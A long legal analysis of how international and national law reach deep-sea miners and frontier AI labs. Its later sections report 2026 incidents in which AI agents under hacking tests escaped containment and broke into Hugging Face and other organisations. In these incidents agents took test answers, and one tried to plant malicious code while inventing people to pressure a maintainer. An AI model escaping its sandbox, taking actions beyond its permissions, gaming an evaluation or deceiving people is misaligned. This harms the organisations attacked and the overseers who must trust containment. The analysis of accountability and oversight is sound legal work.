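In January 2026 NOAA merged exploration and mining permits into a single review (S&P Global, *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters*, 2026). The agency later found the company's combined application in full compliance with the Act, but that finding is not a permit. Two conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of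 International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company expected a permit decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

Other firms are following. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, lists several US-incorporated ventures, some with Canadian parents. One of those parents, Deep Sea Minerals (2026), announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant. The company has no sponsoring state. The NUS Centre for International Law points out that the Authority can at least ask whether Nauru and Tonga have supervised The Metals Company's subsidiaries with due diligence, but has no similar way to check on a company that never sought a sponsor.

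China said in April 2025 that Trump's order violated international law. More than 40 governments, including Britain, Brazil and Mexico, oppose mining in international waters for now, though many do so on environmental grounds and would also oppose a mine that the Authority had approved. None of this binds the United States, which regards mining as a freedom of the high seas. Other states can argue that the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary law, but the United States has objected for decades, and a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it.

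### Whether other states may deal with the company

The Metals Company cannot yet mine using only American suppliers. Its partner, Allseas, has its registered office in Switzerland. Allseas owns the mining ship, the *Hidden Gem*, which is registered in Malta and operated by a Dutch subsidiary. Switzerland, Malta and the Netherlands are all parties to UNCLOS, as is Canada, the home of the parent company.

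Article 137 provides that no state or person may "claim, acquire or exercise rights" over minerals from the Area except under the treaty, and that nobody shall recognise rights claimed, acquired or exercised otherwise. In *Legal Opinion*, written for Greenpeace, Nollkaemper (2026) argues that this rule is unconditional and precise enough to bind Dutch companies directly. He also argues that the Dutch government must refuse legal effect to any dealing in the minerals and take reasonable steps to keep its companies out of the project. But Parliament has passed no law to enforce these articles, so officials apparently cannot fine Allseas or stop the ship, though the government could negotiate or bring a civil claim. Nollkaemper thinks the lack of such a law may itself breach the treaty, the same problem as in the *Alabama* case.

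Eastwood, Chung and Samsonova take a much narrower view in *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*. They argue that Article 137 concerns ownership of the minerals, not finance, engineering or other services, and does not oblige a government to act against companies that provide those services. They read Article 139 as a duty on sponsoring states only, since its wording follows Article 153 and the Authority has applied it through sponsorship. The wider reading would make a government supervise every citizen who advised a mining company abroad. Eastwood is NORI's lawyer in the Hamburg case, so both sides have an interest in the dispute.

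Eastwood and colleagues are probably right that Article 137 does not prohibit every service contract. They also argue that the duty not to recognise ownership does not arise, because the United States is not a party and may lawfully license mining. This is less convincing, since Article 137 bars recognition of any rights claimed outside the treaty, whoever granted them. The Authority's practice supports their view that only sponsoring states have duties under Article 139, but the paragraph that sets out the duty refers to nationality and control. Sponsorship comes up only in the next paragraph, which limits a sponsor's liability for damage. On their reading, a company can avoid supervision under the treaty by not asking for a sponsor, which is a strange result for a regime meant to cover the whole seabed. No court has decided between the two readings.

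### Why ports hold ships better than the treaty holds miners

Port states can inspect ships without the flag state's cooperation. A shipowner can register anywhere, but ships must enter ports to earn money, and enough ports apply the same rules to make registering in a lax state expensive. The seabed regime relies on the sponsoring state and the company's contract with the International Seabed Authority. A company can do without both if a large state outside the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea will license it. The United States, which is not a party, offers a permit, investors and a market, and that may be enough for a mining company.

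Other states still have some leverage over The Metals Company as long as it needs a foreign ship, foreign engineers and the smelter in Japan that has processed its test nodules. A frontier lab that moved abroad would similarly depend on chips, staff and customers in other countries. That leverage over The Metals Company could weaken. The 1980 Act calls for mining ships to be registered in the United States, so the *Hidden Gem* would probably have to leave Malta's registry, and Malta would lose its power over the ship. An American refinery would remove the need for the Japanese smelter. Until one exists, the nodules may have to go to Japan, which has promised not to recognise the company's title to them, and its government would have to decide whether to let them in.

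## What states have agreed so far about frontier AI developers

Governments have negotiated one multilateral treaty devoted to AI, and it is not yet in force. Their other agreements about frontier labs are political statements. The strictest foreign rules that a Californian lab faces are in the European Union's AI Act, under which a company may build its models anywhere but must meet the EU's conditions to sell them in the EU.

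### A treaty about human rights

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius. It covers AI systems from design and training to retirement, but only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party must have measures on matters such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Article 16, which comes closest to the concerns about frontier models, requires each party to have measures for identifying, preventing and mitigating risks, including, where appropriate, a requirement to test systems before their first use.

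The treaty excludes national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Labs often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the research exclusion covers much of what governments worry about. But a test in which an AI agent escaped its controlled environment and read a hospital's patient records would probably fall within the treaty, because privacy is a human right.

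Twenty states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by late October 2026 (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China, India or Russia. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). No EU member state has signed separately, since the Union acts for them, so in practice those three must come from the fifteen other Council members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

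### Whether private labs are covered

A party must apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. This would cover a lab that ran a benefits system for a welfare ministry. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's duties to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

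The 2022 and early 2023 drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention gave governments no such choice. They applied to AI activities whether public or private bodies carried them out (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The negotiators removed that wording in July 2023. Civil-society groups blamed the influence of non-members such as the United States, but it is hard to show which governments wanted the change because the negotiations were confidential.

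Three signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention have declared how they will cover private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to them. The EU will do the same through the AI Act, for private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures" instead. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have not made declarations, which the treaty allows until they ratify.

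The best-known criticism is in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly written before the text was final. In it, Ævarsdóttir (2024) called the treaty's separate approach to the private sector "a significant loophole". She argued that private companies develop and run many AI systems, and that nobody can predict what the treaty will require if each government defines its own duty. She also thought the approach was a step backwards, because European human-rights law already obliges states to protect people from abuses by private actors. The Assembly still approved the draft unanimously, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. It urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratified it.

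The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty says that the duty binds every party. A party must do more than acknowledge a risk; it must adopt or maintain appropriate measures to address it. It need not pass a new law, and the measures may be administrative or even voluntary. The drafters expected governments that did not apply the full duties to private actors to develop their approach over time.

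Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options and reads Article 3(1)(b) as a positive obligation to regulate private actors. On that reading, a government that did nothing would be in breach. A government that had collected signatures on a pledge could claim to have complied, though, and the claim would be difficult to disprove until the pledge had plainly failed. Each party must report on its measures to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the treaty does not provide for outside examiners like those who visit countries under the Anti-Bribery Convention. The critics therefore seem to be right about the likely effect, even if the drafters are right that the duty exists.

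### How the EU reaches a lab in California

For labs that sell in Europe, the EU's AI Act matters more than the convention because the Act regulates companies directly. A general-purpose model provider based outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there.

Since August 2025, all providers of new general-purpose models have had to adopt a policy on complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and provide information to companies that build on the model. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

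Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then:

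- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it.

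The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's availability on the EU market or have it withdrawn. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

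The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €40 billion up to €1.2 billion. These limits do not depend on whether the lab profited from its breach, unlike the gain-based fines that some parties to the Budapest Convention use.

The Act is weakest before a model's release because it generally does not cover research, testing and development at that stage, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agent incidents of 2026, and its next steps may depend on how broadly it can read the exclusion for pre-release work.

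A lab can also leave a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some models that handle images. Its home state can push back, as when President Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. So far the large labs have mostly chosen to comply, presumably because the European market is worth more to them than compliance costs.

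The AI Act protects the rest of the world only incidentally, because a lab that tests a model for European regulators will usually sell the same model elsewhere. But incident reports go to the Commission and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. A government in Africa or Asia has no right to receive them, although it would have a right to safety information about an aircraft on its register.

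### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a worldwide forum that does not make rules, in Geneva in July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the participants' statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human-rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The most promising common theme was wider access to the technology. The next meeting is in May 2027.

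The Security Council can make binding rules, as it did with Resolution 1540. France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

The heads of three AI companies and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, addressed the ambassadors. Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI and rejected the labs' argument that competition forces them to race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for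 fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, Xinhua reported.

The Council's five permanent members can each veto a binding resolution, so their positions matter most:

- **France** argued that AI puts knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses within easier reach in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.
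- **The United States** opposed any move towards international control. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from a research centre at New York University.
- **China** took the opposite side from the United States. It has long wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. It also regulates its own companies more tightly, since providers of many public chatbots must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.
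- **Russia** had objected to a role for the Council at its first AI debate, in July 2023, when it said that specialist forums should discuss the subject.
- **Britain** had called that 2023 debate itself. It has favoured international cooperation on frontier risks since it hosted the first AI safety summit later the same year.

France's argument follows the logic of Security Council Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution on AI could oblige every state to supervise its labs, including states that would never sign a treaty. It would need American consent, which seems unlikely for now given Kratsios's speech.

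China also finds it easier to support UN governance in general terms than to accept a text that would open its labs to foreign inspection. The United States and China have nevertheless reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which thinks such efforts might eventually come together in the UN's broader processes.

### What the Paris signatories promised

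President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published the resulting declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government's version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

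An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new endorsements, which explains why the Dutch list has more states but not why it omits Sakana AI.

The signatories committed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also agreed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. They will share information about serious incidents, including loss of control over an AI system, and the governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

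Developers make the most concrete promise, which is to have a way to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This promise covers a stage that the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention largely leave out. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

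Governments only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that determine who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border harm. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The French and Dutch texts list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not use the word.

The United States did not sign the declaration, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that China, Google and Meta are also absent. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and it sets no shared limits on risk. The table compares its reach with that of the Council of Europe convention.

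| State | Council of Europe convention | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| China | Not signed | Not signed |
| Russia | Not signed | Not signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed, not ratified | Signed |
| France | Through the EU, which has ratified | Signed |
| Canada | Signed, not ratified | Signed |
| Japan | Signed, not ratified | Signed |

The declaration is not a treaty, because nothing in it shows that the states meant to create legal duties for one another. It has no clause on ratification, entry into force or disputes, and the Dutch government classifies it as a diplomatic statement. Companies also signed it, and they could not have signed a treaty. If OpenAI had no way to shut down a model in training, no state would be in breach of international law just because it had signed the declaration.

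A signature can still have legal consequences. The nine governments have acknowledged in writing that developers may lose control of models and that the harm may cross borders, so any of them would find it hard to claim ignorance of the risk under the *Bosnia* test. In many countries, a company that ignores a public promise can also face claims for misleading customers or investors.

### What the United States requires of its labs

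Most of the leading frontier labs are American, so US law matters more than any of these texts. Federal law has no general requirement that developers get a license for frontier models or test them before release. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his return to office in January 2025. Federal testing of models before release has relied on voluntary agreements with the labs.

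AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" after a White House meeting in September 2026, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Officials cannot enforce a moral commitment. But the Council of Europe's explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so if the United States ever ratified the convention, it could offer such an accord as its way of addressing private risks, which is roughly what Ævarsdóttir feared.

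General federal laws still apply to AI labs. Labs may not intentionally hack computers, knowingly help someone make a biological weapon, or deceive consumers about their products. These laws mostly punish harm or deceit after it happens, and the hacking and biological weapons laws may not cover an AI agent that acts unexpectedly.

In the United States, the main rules written for frontier labs come from individual states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk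 from models they use internally.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only in limited circumstances. A break-in that only exposed data might not count. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. California does not license models, and the Act does not let officials block a release.

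New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

No treaty specifically about AI binds the United States. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, under President Biden, and a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. This obligation is very weak, and it would end if the United States made clear that it did not intend to join. US administrations have also supported non-binding texts, including the OECD's 2019 AI principles and the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

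The United States is bound by older, more general international law, including the Biological Weapons Convention, the Budapest Convention, Security Council Resolution 1540 and customary due-diligence duties. If another government accused the United States of failing to supervise an AI lab, California's frontier AI statute would be useful evidence in its defence. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

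## The 2026 AI agent intrusions and what governments owed other states

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested attacked organisations that had no part in the tests. A private American company ran the most damaging test and a British government body ran another, so international law treats the two cases differently.

### What happened in July

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and took them from its database. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and was already containing it when OpenAI's staff contacted the company.

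Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published in August, which found that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used stolen or exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. A team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

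Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic found four incidents in tests that an outside partner had built. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and it broke into three organisations. Meta and Google made similar disclosures, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

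The British case began on 25 July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing seven models on hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters. It stopped the tests within about an hour of finding the problem, told GitHub, which hosts the project, and found no resulting harm.

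### When a government runs the test

There is no evidence that the US government directed OpenAI's test or adopted it afterwards, so the break-in at Hugging Face was not an act of the United States. AISI, however, is part of a British ministry, and under Article 4 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a ministry's conduct counts as the state's. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that a government institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

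Britain probably could not defeat attribution by replying that no official chose the attack. Under Article 7, a state answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and it would be odd if a state were less responsible for its software than for a disobedient employee. The articles were written with people and institutions in mind, and no tribunal has applied them to an AI agent. The simplest approach is to treat the agent as equipment that the institute switched on. Force majeure, the defence for events beyond a state's control, fails if the state assumed the risk. AISI concedes that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

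A state commits a wrongful act only if it also breaks a rule, and Britain's legal position helps it here. Since 2018, British governments have held that a cyber operation abroad breaks no separate rule of sovereignty, and that an operation below the level of force is unlawful mainly when it coerces another state in its own affairs. Tricking a volunteer programmer does not coerce a government. France takes a much stricter view and holds that a state organ violates French sovereignty if it penetrates French computer systems. Whether Britain broke the law may therefore depend on where the affected people and computers were, and on which government's view a court preferred. Even on the French view, the likely remedy would be an acknowledgement or apology, and AISI had already published an account by early August.

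A repeat would be harder to excuse because British officials now know that a written warning to the model is not an adequate precaution. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

### Whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace

In a case involving a private lab, a foreign government would have to rely on the duty of due diligence, and governments disagree about whether that duty binds them online. The best-known statement of it is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. The manual is neither a treaty nor NATO policy. Rule 6 requires a state to take care that nobody uses its territory, or computer infrastructure under its control, for cyber operations that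 affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take "all measures that are feasible in the circumstances" to end such an operation.

The experts thought that a state breaches the rule if it should have known about an operation, even if it did not. But most of them rejected a general duty to monitor networks or to take precautions against operations that have not begun. This seriously limits the rule's use for AI, because the most useful precautions, such as checking that a test environment is sealed, have to come before the test. An agent may have finished its operation before a foreign government complains.

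France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Norway and Costa Rica are among the states that accept a binding duty of due diligence online. In 2024 the EU's members endorsed it jointly, and the African Union endorsed it in its common position. Supporters mainly argue that *Corfu Channel* states a general rule about territory that covers servers as well as coastal waters, so nobody needs to prove a separate customary rule for computers.

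The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand doubt that the duty exists. The United States told a group of UN experts in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice, or the belief that the practice is legally required, to support a general obligation. Britain and New Zealand point to a 2015 UN norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber acts. Governments adopted it as a voluntary norm, which suggests that they did not think they were already bound. Israel has argued that states' cooperation against cyberattacks is voluntary. There is also a practical objection, that a strict duty would fall most heavily on countries with many servers and could push governments to monitor everyone's traffic.

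American practice is less consistent than American doctrine. After a criminal gang shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line, in 2021, President Biden told Vladimir Putin that he expected Russia to act against ransomware groups on its soil even if the Russian state did not sponsor them. He did not call this a legal duty, but after demanding this of Russia, the United States will find it awkward to deny that it owes other states similar action.

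The sceptics are probably right that no special custom for cyberspace has formed. Their answer to the claim that none is needed is weaker, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has not ruled on that claim. Any state that sued the United States over an AI agent would also have to contend with the country's public rejection of the due-diligence rule five years before the intrusions.

### The United States and the Hugging Face break-in

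If a court accepted the duty, it would ask the questions about due care that emerge from the rulings since the *Alabama*, starting with what the state knew. American officials knew of the general danger before July. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former national-security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that specialists had expected an incident of this kind, though he had thought criminals would cause it. Shortly before the incident, the government had used export-control directives to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, so it is hard to claim that nobody in Washington took such capabilities seriously.

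There is no public evidence that officials knew about OpenAI's particular test. As far as the record shows, the warnings of May and June stayed inside the company, and federal law did not require OpenAI to pass them on. A claimant would argue under the *Bosnia* test that the United States should have known. The Tallinn experts' rejection of a duty to monitor supports the United States. On this question, the United States has a reasonable defence for the period before 16 July but none afterwards, when four of its largest AI developers had reported similar incidents.

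The United States clearly has the capacity to act. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, and the federal government can compel documents, restrict exports and, if Congress gives it the power, inspect premises. It has more influence over a frontier lab than Serbia ever had over the Bosnian Serb army.

Gravity is the weakest part of the claim. The intruders took credentials, code and some internal data from one company, Hugging Face, and nobody has reported injuries or disruption to public services. That does not look like a serious adverse consequence for a state. A claimant could reply that the court in the climate opinion asked how likely and grave the possible harm was, and that the same skills could kill people if directed at a hospital or an electricity grid. But that test comes from environmental law, and the Tallinn rule requires actual consequences.

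Federal hacking law requires intent, and no federal statute specified how OpenAI had to contain a test. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the models. California's frontier AI law was already in force but may not have covered the break-in. Since the *Alabama* case, a country has not been able to excuse a failure of due diligence by pointing to gaps in its own law.

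By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Senator Josh Hawley that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said his department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate crimes. President Trump resisted calls for more oversight, though he announced an AI czar and a task force. Hawley opened an inquiry, and members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive asking for answers, as Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported.

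Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to see whether its safety controls had broken consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general then subpoenaed the company too (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). California sued in November, and OpenAI complained that the case "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

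The state officials' actions would help the United States before an international court, because they count as acts of the United States. Private lawsuits would help less, though they show that people can bring claims in its courts. None of this obliges any lab to contain its next test. If another American lab's agent did serious damage abroad, a claimant could argue that Washington had been warned of the risk in July 2026 and had left containment to the companies.

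### Who could complain

A due-diligence claim also needs an injured state, and in the Hugging Face case there may not be one. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, but it is an American company based in New York. The agents also entered the account of a customer of Modal Labs, which is American too. If an American lab's agents broke into American computers, no other state's rights were involved and American law governs the matter.

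The founders' French nationality would not by itself entitle France to bring a claim. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ held that Belgium could not claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. France would need an injury of its own, such as the agents entering servers on French territory or taking data from French public bodies. The public accounts do not include the locations of the 41 servers.

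The company has not sought redress itself. *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but planned no legal action for the time being. A government can still complain, but governments seldom do so when the victim has not pursued the matter.

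The British incident has a more obvious foreign element, since GitHub is American. In principle, the United States has a better attribution argument against Britain than any state has against the United States, even though an American company made the model. But the attack failed, GitHub cooperated with AISI, and neither government accepts the broad rules on which a complaint would rest. Only the less harmful incident can be attributed to a state, so the more harmful one raises only the disputed due-diligence duty.

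### If the lab were Chinese

If a Chinese lab's agents escaped a similar test and broke into a cloud company in Germany, with serious consequences, Germany would be an injured state. Germany accepts the duty of due diligence. China's position is less clear, but research institutes close to the Chinese government list due diligence among the obligations that come with sovereignty in cyberspace. China would find it hard to reject the duty outright because it has built its diplomacy on cyber sovereignty.

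China would find it harder than the United States to claim it did not know, because it collects more information. It requires security assessments for public chatbots, and since November 2025 it has required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours. However, the assessments do not cover internal tests, and the reporting rules may not cover a lab whose own agents are the attackers. China's capacity to act is at least equal to that of the United States, because its officials can halt a product informally and "secure and controllable" technology is an established policy aim, as Graham Webster of Stanford University told Hendrix.

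Proof would be the main difficulty. OpenAI published a technical report under pressure from Congress, state attorneys general and the press. A Chinese lab might publish nothing, and Germany could not send investigators. Germany could ask a court to draw inferences, as in *Corfu Channel*, but China has not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, so probably no court would hear the case.

Chinese labs also release many of their strongest models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. If a user in Brazil ran such a model and it attacked a German company, Brazil would have territorial control over the machines, while China would have very little control. A home state therefore has to exercise due diligence over open models before their release. Beijing appears to have considered limiting exports of model weights, but Webster read Xi Jinping's July speech at the World AI Conference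 as a signal that releases would continue for now. In this case, an open Chinese model helped the victim, Hugging Face, which used it to analyse the attack because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

If the victims were American, the US government could impose sanctions or restrict chip exports without alleging a breach of international law, as it often has. To claim that China had committed a breach by failing to supervise the lab, it would have to abandon its 2021 statement, and other governments could then cite the new position against it.

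### Precaution and the right to life

Some lawyers think states already have a duty to regulate AI, whatever the status of due diligence in cyberspace. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden rely on the precautionary principle, under which a state should not postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law, so it applies beyond the environment. In their view, combined with the right to life in human-rights treaties, it obliges states to take regulatory action against the risk of human extinction from AI, which some experts consider real but nobody can yet prove.

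The right-to-life half of the argument has a solid basis. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life, and the committee that monitors the treaty reads it as requiring states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. Since extinction would kill a state's own people, the argument avoids the dispute over whether human-rights treaties protect foreigners abroad. The United States, which denies that they do, has ratified the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so applying the argument to China would require a right to life in customary international law.

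The precautionary argument is weaker. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a river treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. In its 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend towards making the approach customary law. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body thought the principle's status outside environmental law was unclear. The ICJ also had decades of shared scientific reports to draw on when it ruled on climate change, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about how likely extinction is and how it could happen.

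Critics of precaution in general, including the American law professor Cass Sunstein, object that it can forbid every option, because inaction also carries risks. Delaying AI might delay a cancer treatment. Druzin and his co-authors can answer that extinction, unlike delay, is irreversible. That answer justifies some regulation but does not establish which kind, so a state with a modest reporting law could say it had acted. Their argument is therefore a much weaker basis for a legal claim than for negotiating a treaty.

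The intrusions lend some support to the first step of the argument because they show that developers can lose control of capable models, but they do not show a threat to life. A court could accept that AISI and OpenAI did not expect what their agents did and still find extinction too remote to trigger a legal duty.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), former State Department chief lawyer Harold Koh, who served under President Obama, and Walton argue that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The warnings already have one legal effect, because when the heads of the leading labs tell the Security Council that their products could cause grave harm, every government present has notice of the risk.

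### The European Commission's questions

The strongest official pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic has come from the European Commission. Both labs first gave it documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

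On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

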